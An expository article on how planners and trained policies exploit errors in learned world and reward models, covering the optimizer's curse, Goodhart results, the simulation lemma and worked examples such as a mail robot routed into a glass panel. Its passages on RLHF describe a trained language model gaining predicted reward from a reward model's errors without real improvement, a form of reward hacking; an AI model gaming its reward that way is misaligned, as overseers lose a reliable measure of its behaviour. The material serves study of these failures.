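# Errors in learned models when a planner searches for high-scoring plans

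## Learned models, planners and two ways a model can be wrong

Many AI systems choose actions using a learned model, which is a function that engineers fit to recorded data. The model predicts what would follow from an action, or how good the result would be. The system compares the predictions for different plans and carries out the plan with the best predicted result. This avoids real trials, which take time and can do damage. But the system's behaviour then depends on predictions about actions nobody has yet taken, and if an error makes a bad plan look best, the system will choose it. Researchers disagree on whether this is a distinct safety problem or ordinary inaccuracy.

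### Models, policies and planners

A world model predicts what will happen next. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a car-racing video game out of two neural networks. One network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, and the other predicts the next list from the current one and the driver's action. They trained the networks on 10,000 runs of random driving. A reward model predicts how good an outcome is, and is often trained on people's choices between pairs of outcomes. A value model predicts the total reward still to come.

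None of these chooses actions, so a system also needs a policy or a planner. A policy is a controller that maps each state to an action (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In the racing game, the policy had only 867 adjustable numbers, while the world model had about 4.8 million. A planner instead tries many candidate plans on the model each time it must act, and keeps the one the model scores best. Training a policy inside a world model involves a similar search, only earlier, so the difference between the two matters less than it may seem.

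The simplest way to use a learned model is to work out the best behaviour for the model, then use that behaviour in the real world as if the model were correct. This is called the certainty equivalence approximation, and Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose a mail robot in an office building has a world model that predicts its next position from its current position and movement. The model is right everywhere except at one glass panel between the mail room and the laboratory, where it predicts that the robot will pass through. The real route, through the door, is 40 metres long, and the imaginary one through the panel is 10. Staff who steer the robot by hand always use the door, so the predictions are correct on their trips. A planner that searches for the shortest route sends the robot into the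 glass. The panel is a blind spot, a set of inputs on which the model is badly wrong but tests on ordinary data do not reveal the error.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, illustrate the same error with a maze, in which a predicted run reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. They use it to show that training a world model requires asking people different questions from those used to train a reward model. Someone asked which run does the task better may pick the three-step run, and a reward model that learns from this answer will favour the impossible route. They may well reject that run if asked which one is physically realistic.

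### One planning step in numbers

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a popular and simple planner. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) runs it on several tasks, including one with two rooms separated by a wall with a door. In that task, a plan is a sequence of 25 movements. The planner draws 300 sequences at random, runs the world model on each, and measures how far the predicted end lies from an image of the goal. It keeps the 30 sequences whose predicted ends are closest to the goal, fits a new distribution to them and draws 300 new sequences from it. After 30 such rounds, it has scored 9,000 candidates, which is its search budget. It returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan.

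In most of the first-round sequences for the office building, the predicted robot circles in the mail room or bumps into desks. But a few sequences happen to drift into the glass panel, and the model predicts that these end in the laboratory, so they rank among the best 30. The second round draws its sequences near them. More of the new ones cross the panel, some more directly, and a few rounds later almost every candidate does. The search has rarely tried the route by the door, because it takes a long run of well-matched movements that random draws seldom produce. As Tian and colleagues point out, some low-cost candidates really are good and others have a low cost only because the model underestimates it, and the ranking treats both alike.

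Planners usually replan as they go. In this approach, called model predictive control, the robot executes part of the plan, observes the result and plans again from there. Ibarz and colleagues recommend this for real robots, together with shorter plans, to limit errors that build up and to recover from model exploitation. How much it helps depends on the error. If the robot overshoots a turn, the next plan starts from its true position and can correct the mistake. If it bumps into the glass, its model hasn't changed, so the next search will probably return the same route. Someone has to add the collision to the data and refit the model, which Ibarz and colleagues also recommend. If the model had mistaken an open stairwell for a corridor, the robot would fall before it could replan.

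### The average error and the error at the chosen plan

Let s(x) be the real score of a plan x and m(x) the score that the model predicts. Then e(x) = m(x) − s(x) is the error, positive where the model is too optimistic. If plan x comes up in ordinary use with probability p(x), the passive model error is the average

E = Σ p(x) · |e(x)|.

The other quantity is e(c), the error at the plan c that has the highest predicted score.

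No term of the sum is negative, so E is at least p(c) · |e(c)|, and therefore |e(c)| ≤ E / p(c). This is the tightest bound the average gives. The bound gets weaker as the chosen plan becomes rarer in ordinary use, and there is no bound if the plan never occurs there.

In the building example, suppose the score is minus the length of the trip in metres, and a crash counts as 200 metres because somebody has to fetch the robot. The door route's predicted and actual scores are both −40. The panel route has a predicted score of −10 and an actual score of −200, an error of 190 metres. If one ordinary trip in 100,000 runs at the panel, the passive model error is 190/100,000 metres, or about two millimetres. Most reviewers would pass such a model. But a planner that searches for short routes between those two rooms will choose the panel route every time, with the full error of 190 metres.

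The direction of the error matters too. If the model overrated every route by 190 metres, the ranking would still be right and the robot would use the door. The loss from trusting the model is at most e(c) − e(b), where b is the plan that is really best, because m(c) is at least as high as m(b). Underrating a route, for example by predicting that an open door is locked, may cause a detour, but it doesn't lead the planner to seek out that route. The error can also go unnoticed permanently, because the robot never tries the door. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) say in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model errs, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

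*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, describes the gap as a difference between two distributions. The data come from states visited under one pattern of behaviour, but the planner queries the model at states its own plans would visit, and it picks those plans for their score.

A guarantee that holds under search has to use the model's worst-case error instead of its average error. Arumugam and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a planner restricted to a set of policies. The total loss is at most the loss from the restriction plus twice the model's largest error on any policy in the set. Adding policies to the set never increases the loss from the restriction, but it never reduces the model's largest error either.

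Two models that look equally good on ordinary data can differ by almost half in the reward a planner earns with them. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed this deliberately in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They started with a learned model of cart-pole, a standard task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Using this model, a CEM planner earned a reward of 176. They then adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of accuracy on validation data. The reward dropped to 98, while accuracy rose slightly.

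The researchers deliberately searched for such a model, so that experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. A survey of 1,000 cart-pole models in the same paper gives some idea. Models that were more accurate on validation data from expert runs tended to earn more reward. When accuracy was measured on data that covered the whole range of states, Lambert and colleagues saw no clear trend.

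### Four situations that the word "error" covers

The mail robot's model can be wrong about places the robot often visits. For example, it may underestimate how long the busy corridor takes at noon. Because the robot drives there daily, any test on ordinary trips will show this error, in proportion to how common the trip is.

The robot can also reach an unfamiliar place by accident. Suppose a burst pipe closes the corridor, a caretaker pushes the robot aside, and it ends up facing the glass panel. The model is wrong there, but the robot didn't get there by following a high-scoring plan, and a larger search budget would not have made the encounter more likely. Some writers confuse this with the case where the planner's search leads to the error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give as an example of model exploitation a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath its chassis and drove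 on, dragging the person. From their description, the accident seems to have been caused by a rare input that no search had selected.

When a planner chooses plans by their predicted score, it also selects for errors that raise the score. Optimistic errors therefore appear more often in the chosen plans than among all the candidates, by an amount that depends on how many candidates the planner compares and how widely the errors vary. This doesn't require intent. Levine and colleagues write of a policy "intentionally" producing states outside the data, but the mechanism they describe is maximisation, which would work the same way in a planner with no representation of its model's limits.

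Unlike the planner, an outside attacker exploits the model's errors deliberately. Someone who wants the robot to crash can paste a picture of an open doorway on a solid wall. The attacker need not care about the robot's score, and can use pessimistic errors as easily as optimistic ones, for example by putting a picture of a wall over a real door. The attacker can also change things that the planner cannot, such as what the wall looks like. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the same distinction between outside adversaries and the optimiser itself.

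As Tian and colleagues point out, planning resembles the way researchers fool image classifiers. The researchers adjust an image until the classifier labels it a cat with high confidence, though it may look nothing like a cat. In planning, the actions take the place of the image and the goal takes the place of "cat". Tian and colleagues therefore call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will succeed but it fails when executed, and genuine if executing it reaches the goal. The term "adversarial" describes only the outcome, so it requires no adversary, and a plan that fails through bad luck in an unfamiliar corridor would also fit the definition.

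### Where the phrase "model exploitation" came from

In reinforcement learning, to exploit normally means to collect reward using what one already knows, as opposed to exploring. The word has also acquired a negative sense. According to the history in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the older terms for this problem were "model bias" and "compounding error", which the field inherited from control theory. Around 2018 researchers began to write of policies "exploiting" the regions where a model is uncertain, and this became a set phrase after two papers, one by Ha and Schmidhuber and the other *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). Arumugam and colleagues use a related term, "planner overfitting", based on an analogy with fitting too flexible a curve to too few points. The analogy suggests the usual statistical remedy, which is to choose from a smaller set of candidates.

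Neither founding paper gives a clear example of a search exploiting a model's errors. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of Ha and Schmidhuber's work, warns that an agent can find a policy that fools the model. Its best-known case is a shooting game in which the player must dodge fireballs. In one version of the learned game, no fireballs ever formed, so any policy trained there would get the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time but do worse than random play in the real game. That model overrates nearly every policy, so finding its error takes no search. *When to Trust Your Model* looked for exploitation and reported little. On a simulated hopping robot, the model's predicted returns for a trained policy closely tracked the real ones. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate returns, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates.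 The paper attributes these results to its method's use of short stretches of prediction.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports similarly small gaps between predicted and actual returns for a planner that replans at every step, based on one task with three training seeds and ten test episodes per seed. Optimising against a model therefore does not always lead to exploitation. Short predictions and frequent replanning may be enough to keep it small, at least on tasks like these.

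Definitions of exploitation also differ. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if two policies rank in one order under the model and in the opposite order in the real world. This is a property of the model, whether or not anyone searches for plans. Here, model exploitation has a narrower meaning: a planner or policy gains predicted value from the model's errors and not from the real world.

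### A form that experiments can test

Researchers can test for the narrower sense by keeping the model fixed, and with it the passive model error, while they enlarge the search budget and execute the plans. Tian and colleagues provide a measure for this, the adversarial rate. They execute the planner's current plan after every round of search. Among the problems solved by the plan from at least one round, the adversarial rate is the share that the final plan fails to solve. They note that it can be high even when validation loss is normal and success with replanning is good.

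The measure can be used only in a simulator, or in a world where failures do little harm. It also leaves out any problem that the planner never solved, so a mail robot whose every plan runs into the glass adds nothing to the rate.

If real results improve or level off as the search budget grows, average accuracy gives users most of the information they need, and better data is the natural remedy. If results get worse while the model stays the same, the search is causing harm that average accuracy doesn't measure. The question then is whether more search increases the harm at equal average accuracy and, if so, whether developers need tests and remedies other than those they already use for ordinary inaccuracy.

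## The statistics of picking the best-scoring plan

When a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, that score tends to be too high. This happens even if each prediction is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions, because a plan is more likely to be picked when the model overestimates its score. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

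### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019) sets it out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. As before, m is the predicted score, s the true score, c the plan with the highest predicted score and b the plan that is really best. Then

m(c) − s(c) ≥ m(c) − s(b) ≥ m(b) − s(b).

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true score than b, and the second because no plan has a higher predicted score than c. The estimates don't affect which plan is b, so b's error averages zero. The chosen plan's error therefore averages zero or more. Ties aside, it averages exactly zero only if the planner always picks b.

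The overestimate is large even with a few options. If three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. The overestimate shrinks when the true values differ, because the highest estimate then usually belongs to the best option and depends less on error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper reported an overestimate of 0.22 because of a mistake in a simulation.

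The curse is one-sided because the planner acts only on high estimates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example with a single option. A language-model system proposes a change to itself, tests it and keeps it if the test shows a gain. Suppose the change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the test is unbiased, with normal noise of standard deviation e. The system accepts the change only when the noise exceeds e, which happens 16% of the time, and in those cases the test overrates the change by 1.53e on average. Otherwise, the system rejects the change. If it rejected a good change, it would miss an improvement but be no worse off than before.

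### Normal errors: search disappoints but helps

Suppose the true values of plans and the model's errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan's predicted score is the sum of its true value and the model's error, so predicted scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414.

The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.508. Predicted scores have a standard deviation of 1.414, so the best-scoring of 100 plans has an average predicted score of 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the variance of the predicted score, so a plan's true value is on average half its predicted score, or about 1.77 here. For 10,000 plans, the largest draw averages 3.852, which gives an average predicted score of 3.852 × 1.414 = 5.45 and an average true value of 2.72.

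*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the general formula for the average overestimate as (1 − h²) · σ · κ, where h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the average value of the largest of the standard normal draws. For the larger search here, the average overestimate is 0.5 × 1.414 × 3.852 = 2.72.

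In the larger search, the model overestimates the chosen plan by more, 2.72 instead of 1.77, but the chosen plan is also better. This is ordinary inaccuracy, so making the model more accurate helps. Halving the standard deviation of the errors would raise the true value of the best-scoring of 10,000 plans from 2.72 to about 3.4, and a perfect model would raise it to 3.85.

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates by combining them with prior expectations, which in this example means halving every score. The chosen plan's corrected estimate and its actual score would then both average 2.72. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the planner would pick the same plan. The method can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, if someone knows which ones. Ben-Haim raises this as the method's main difficulty, since the analyst has to obtain the probability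 distributions.

### One bad plan in 10,000

Suppose the model also has a blind spot, so that one plan in 10,000 has a predicted score of +10 and a true value of −10, much like the mail robot's route through the glass panel. Each of these errors has size 20, so together they add 20/10,000 = 0.002 to the average error size, raising it from 0.798 to 0.800. Mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, rises by 4%. But a tester who measures either quantity on 1,000 random plans has a 90% chance of drawing none of the blind-spot plans.

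A planner that draws the bad plan will choose it. The chance that any of 10,000 ordinary plans scores above 10 is less than one in a hundred million. The chance of drawing at least one bad plan among K is 1 − 0.9999^K, which is 0.995% for 100 plans and 63.21% for 10,000. The average true value of the chosen plan is then:

- for 100 plans, 0.99005 × 1.773 − 0.00995 × 10 = 1.66;
- for 10,000 plans, 0.3679 × 2.724 − 0.6321 × 10 = −5.32.

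| Plans compared | Predicted score, no blind spot | True value, no blind spot | Chance of meeting the blind spot | True value with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 63% | −5.32 |

The true value of the chosen plan peaks when the search covers about 200 plans. It falls below zero, roughly the value of a random plan, soon after 2,000. The predicted score doesn't reflect this drop. With the blind spot, it averages 8.3 for a search of 10,000 plans.

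Now suppose the model errs in the opposite direction, giving one plan in 10,000 a score of −10 when it is really worth +10. This adds the same 0.002 to the average error, but the planner never picks that plan and still averages 2.72 from a search of 10,000. It would average 7.3 if the model scored the plan correctly, so the error loses a large gain, but the planner does no worse than if the plan did not exist.

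Manheim (2019) names the two cases in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. In "regressional" inaccuracy, noise makes the relation between score and goal inexact, and the bias grows with optimisation, as in the normal-distribution example. In "extremal" failures, the model leaves out factors that matter only in the unusual conditions that optimisation reaches. He distinguishes both from failures that other agents cause.

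More data of the same kind may not remove an extremal failure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with one adjustable treatment, such as a dose between 0 and 1, and unlimited past data spread evenly over that range. The fitted model's mean squared error can be arbitrarily close to zero, yet the model still recommends the maximum dose, which has no real benefit. The model fails because it has the wrong form, not because of sampling noise that more data could average out.

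### Does any optimisation magnify errors?

Scott Garrabrant's 2018 essay *Optimization Amplifies* argues that optimisation can make rare outcomes likely. A standard normal draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of 100,000 draws exceeds 4 about 96% of the time. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% for a single draw also counts draws below −4.) He adds in a note that he does not mean only adversarial optimisation, and that "any optimization at all messes with small probabilities and errors drastically".

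His other example shows how a tiny error in the objective can decide the outcome. Draw numbers at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the result is near 1 about 51% of the time and near 0 otherwise. With 10,000 draws, it is almost certainly near 1, because at least one draw will almost certainly exceed 0.998, which is further from 0.499 than 0 is. Moving the target to 0.501 makes the result of 10,000 draws almost certainly near 0, but barely changes the odds with ten.

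The blind-spot calculation supports Garrabrant's claim. Comparing plans raised a probability of 0.01% to 63% without an adversary. But search also magnifies the small chance of finding an excellent plan, which is why it helped in the normal example. The claim is right about the size of the effect and does not establish whether the true value of the chosen plan goes up or down.

### Light and heavy tails

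The result of picking the best-scoring plan depends partly on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, as it does for many financial losses. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove results for both light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They model a search as picking at random among plans whose predicted score exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of the true values and have light enough tails, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected plans also rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed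 and the true values have much lighter tails, the average true value of the selected plans falls back to the average over all plans.

A plan can score 10 because its value is 5 and the model's error is 5, or because its value is 0 and the error is 10. If value and error are independent and both standard normal, the first combination is about 70 billion times more likely. If value is still normal but the chance of an error of size x falls only as 1/x⁴, the second combination is about 17,000 times more likely. In that case, almost every plan with a very high score is an average plan with a huge error.

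Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs differ from the original's. This penalty may not help when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model can give total probability c/t to outputs that score above t, which raises its average predicted reward to at least c. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero, because the model behaves as before almost all the time. Its average predicted reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while its true value hardly changes.

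They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. Most of their checks suggested light tails, and one was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

If those errors were also independent of true quality, more search should keep helping. But other researchers have measured true quality falling as optimisation against a reward model continues. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent.

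### When the worst plans get the largest errors

Whether a plan's error is independent of its true value matters more than how heavy the error's tails are, if the concern is that search does harm and not just that it wastes effort. If the error is independent, a better plan is always at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one, so the chosen plan is on average at least as good as a random one. Heavy tails can cancel the benefit of searching, but they cannot make the average result worse than random choice. For that to happen, bad plans must tend to get larger optimistic errors than good ones.

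The blind spot in the worked example has this property, because the error of +20 occurs only on plans worth −10. Real models are likely to have it too. A world model that leaves out crashes makes no error on plans that avoid them, but it greatly overestimates the value of plans that contain one, and the error grows with the severity of the crash.

Several results show what dependence can do:

- Kwa and colleagues describe a model that measures very good and very bad plans exactly, but is noisy about middling ones, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. The highest scores nevertheless go to middling plans with lucky errors, so the benefit of search stops growing. They put its limit at 0. It works out at 1, the top of the noisy range, but the gain is bounded either way.
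- El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct errors with mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but with a thicker tail on worse plans. The true value of the selected plans can then fall without limit.
- Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow normal values and errors to be correlated. For a high predicted score m, the average true value is about m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true values, b that of the errors and c their covariance. In the first worked example a = b = 1 and c = 0, which gives one half.

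Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive. Otherwise it can be negative. For example, if the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values and a correlation of −0.75 with them, then a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, and the fraction is −0.25. Each extra point of predicted score then lowers the true value by a quarter of a point on average. Both distributions are normal in this example, so light tails alone do not make search safe.

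A score can correlate highly with value over all plans and still be uninformative among the plans it ranks highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective a user can be before this happens. With a correlation of 0.99 and independent errors that have thick power-law tails, the user should take at least the top 14% of plans. With normal errors and the same correlation, their rough formula puts the limit near one plan in 50 billion.

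### Looking at the top of the ranking

There is also an exact way to work out what a search will deliver, whatever the shape of the errors. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Give each answer a rank u from 0 to 1 by its score, and let Q(u) be the average true value at that rank. The average true value of the winner is

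V = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1.

The factor N · u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's rank. As N grows, almost all of the density lies within a few multiples of 1/N from the top. In the blind-spot example, Q(u) is −10 for the top 0.01% of the ranking, and integrating the density over that part gives the 63% from before. A tester who wants to know how a search of 10,000 plans will perform therefore needs true values for plans near the top 0.01%, and a random sample of practical size contains hardly any such plans.

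*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the same selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. A wrong answer can get the top score even if wrong answers score lower on average, provided their scores vary more. For example, if scores are normally distributed, correct answers might have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A wrong answer is then as likely as a correct one to score above 2, but about 200 times as likely to score above 5. A small search therefore benefits mostly from the higher average of the correct answers, but a very large one almost always returns a wrong answer.

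### When a score leaves something out

Search can do harm even when the errors are not random. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world has several features, all valuable, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A proxy, meaning a simplified score, counts only some of the features. Maximising it eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used on those features could have raised the score instead.

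Neth gives an example in which true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 if the starting state is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the starting state is (2, 2).

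Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had offered a mathematical condition, compactness, for when optimisation becomes harmful. Neth finds it both too weak and too strong. It guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. He proposes two others:

- *Minimal Balance*: every best state has some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state.
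- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and any feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then ends below the starting point.

Unlike the start at (2, 2), the start at (3, 3) meets Actual Balance. For the mail robot, a score that counts only travel time leaves out how much room the robot gives people. If the robot already keeps a reasonable distance, and no time saved would make up for brushing past everyone, a long enough search for fast routes will make things worse. Neth's results concern only the long run, and he says they imply nothing about how soon the decline begins. A planner with a small search budget may stop well before then.

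### Real planners do not draw independent plans

The worked examples assume that the plans' errors are independent. In practice plans share errors, because the same model scores them all and many pass through the same places. Smith and Winkler, in an example reproduced by Ben-Haim, consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are always the same, which removes the optimizer's curse.

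Shared errors within a blind spot can be more dangerous when a planner refines its candidates. The cross-entropy method from the previous section draws 300 plans at random in its first round. If one plan in 10,000 falls in the blind spot, that round has only a 3% chance of including one, whereas 9,000 independent draws would have a 59% chance. If the first round misses, later rounds may concentrate on a different region and never come near the blind spot. But if plans near the blind spot also score well, each round moves closer to it, and the planner can reach plans so rare that independent draws would almost never produce them. The planner's chance of reaching the blind spot can therefore be well below or well above 59%, depending on how the predicted scores slope around it.

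## Theorems on planning many steps ahead with a wrong model

A model that is slightly wrong about each step can be badly wrong about a plan of a hundred steps, because each prediction starts from the one before. Theorists have worked out how much reward a planner can lose this way, and what model accuracy and data are needed to limit the loss. Most of their results concern policies, but the same reasoning applies to plans.

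### How the planner's loss splits in two

Let b now be the policy that is really best and c the policy that the model scores highest, with s for real scores and m for predicted ones as before. By using c instead of b, the planner loses

s(b) − s(c) = [s(b) − m(b)] + [m(c) − s(c)] − [m(c) − m(b)].

As before, the last bracket cannot be negative, so the loss is at most the amount by which the model underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Lobel and Parr (2024) show this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. For the mail robot, the three brackets are 0, 190 and 30 metres, so the loss is 160 metres.

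Engineers can reduce the underrating by recording good behaviour, such as the trips on which staff steer the robot through the door. The best policy depends only on the world, so they know roughly where the model has to be accurate. The overrating is harder to control because it applies to whichever policy the search selects, and the search tends to favour policies that the model overrates. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove a version of the split that adds up the errors step by step in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* The chosen policy and the model's errors come from the same dataset, so the overrating is subject to the optimizer's curse. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss "spurious correlation".

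Keeping the underrating small only requires the model to score one good policy about right, but keeping the overrating small requires it not to overrate any policy by much, since the search could return any of them. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) illustrates this with a choice among 1,000 actions. The first action succeeds 99% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others. At least one of those 999 single trials almost certainly succeeded, which gives its action an estimated success rate of 100%. The first action almost certainly failed at least once in 10,000 trials, so its estimate is slightly lower. A planner that trusts the estimates will therefore pick an action that nearly always fails, even though the average error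 of the estimates, weighted by each action's share of the data, is only about 0.0025.

### The simulation lemma

The standard bound on a model's error over many steps is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so that no policy can earn more than h in total. Let r be the model's largest error about the reward of any one step. Let δ be its largest transition error, meaning the greatest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and action. Then, for every policy,

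|predicted value − real value| ≤ r · h + δ · h · (h − 1).

An error about rewards adds at most r per step, so its total effect grows in proportion to the horizon. A transition error can have a larger effect, because if the model predicts the wrong state for the robot at one step, it may also get the rewards of all later steps wrong. The model can make a new error of this kind at every step, so the total effect grows with roughly the square of the horizon.

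For long horizons the original lemma is too pessimistic, because it counts the same probability as misplaced many times over. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. This gives the bound

h − h · (1 − r) / (1 + (h − 1) · δ),

which no one can improve without further assumptions. A model reaches it if, for example, it wrongly predicts a probability δ at each step of falling out of a state that in fact pays the full reward forever. The table compares the two bounds for a transition error of 0.01 and no error about rewards.

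| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Original bound on the error | Tightest bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 101 | 101 | 101 | 50.5 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 10,010 | 910 |

When the effective horizon is 101 steps, a model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step can still misestimate a policy's value by half the possible reward.

Because r and δ are worst-case errors, the lemma holds for all policies at once, including the one a search returns, whatever the search budget. The planner therefore loses at most twice the bound. A small average error does not guarantee this. The mail robot's model misplaces all the probability at the glass panel, so δ is 1 and the lemma allows almost any loss. Sampling cannot measure δ, because the sample may miss the state and action where the error is largest.

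### Shorter horizons for poorer models

Because the damage grows with the horizon, a planner with a poor model may do better by planning less far ahead than the task requires. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that would be best under at least one possible set of transitions. If the planner counts only immediate rewards, transitions don't matter, so only one policy can be best, barring ties. As the horizon grows, more policies can be best, and none that could be best before is ruled out. In a task with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best if the horizon is long enough. A longer horizon therefore increases the number of policies that errors in the transitions can lead the planner to choose, much as a larger search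 budget does.

They then bound the loss for a model built from n samples of each action in each state. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

(H − h) + 2h² · √( ln(2 · S · A · N / q) / 2n ).

H is the task's effective horizon and h is the planner's. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that can be best at horizon h, and q is the chance that the bound fails. The term H − h is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The rest comes from errors in the model and grows with h. More data reduces these errors, so a longer horizon works better.

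The formula is too loose to be useful for choosing a horizon. With ten states, two actions, a task horizon of 100 and 20 samples of each action, its 95% confidence bound on the loss is at least 99.8 out of a possible 100 for every planning horizon. But the predicted pattern appears in experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks of this size, built models from 2 to 20 samples per action and planned with different horizons. As the horizon grew, the model's predicted value for the chosen policy kept rising, while the policy's real value rose at first and then fell. With more samples, the best horizon was longer. Arumugam and colleagues later obtained the same pattern, and a near mirror image of it when they kept the horizon fixed and planned for an agent that acts at random some of the time.

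Every action in these models had some data, so the models had sampling noise everywhere but no blind spots. When a model does have a blind spot, a shorter horizon can make the problem worse. A planner that looks only 20 metres ahead would find the 10-metre route through the glass and miss the 40-metre route by the door. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes setting the horizon separately for each state, according to the largest cumulative model error around it. The system learns these errors from experience, so it could plan far ahead in familiar corridors and less far where its predictions have failed. But it can't learn about an error in a place it has no experience of, and the mail robot has never driven at the panel.

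### Almost every imperfect model misranks some policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead considers whether a model ranks policies in the right order. The paper calls a model exploitable if it reverses the real order of any two policies. Its main theorem is that, on a rich enough set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the world does, or unless either the model or the world gives every policy the same value.

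A set of policies is rich enough if it contains some policy and every policy reached by slightly changing its action probabilities, in any combination. Examples are the set of all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state, the set of nearly deterministic policies, and the set of policies whose value is within some fixed margin of the best.

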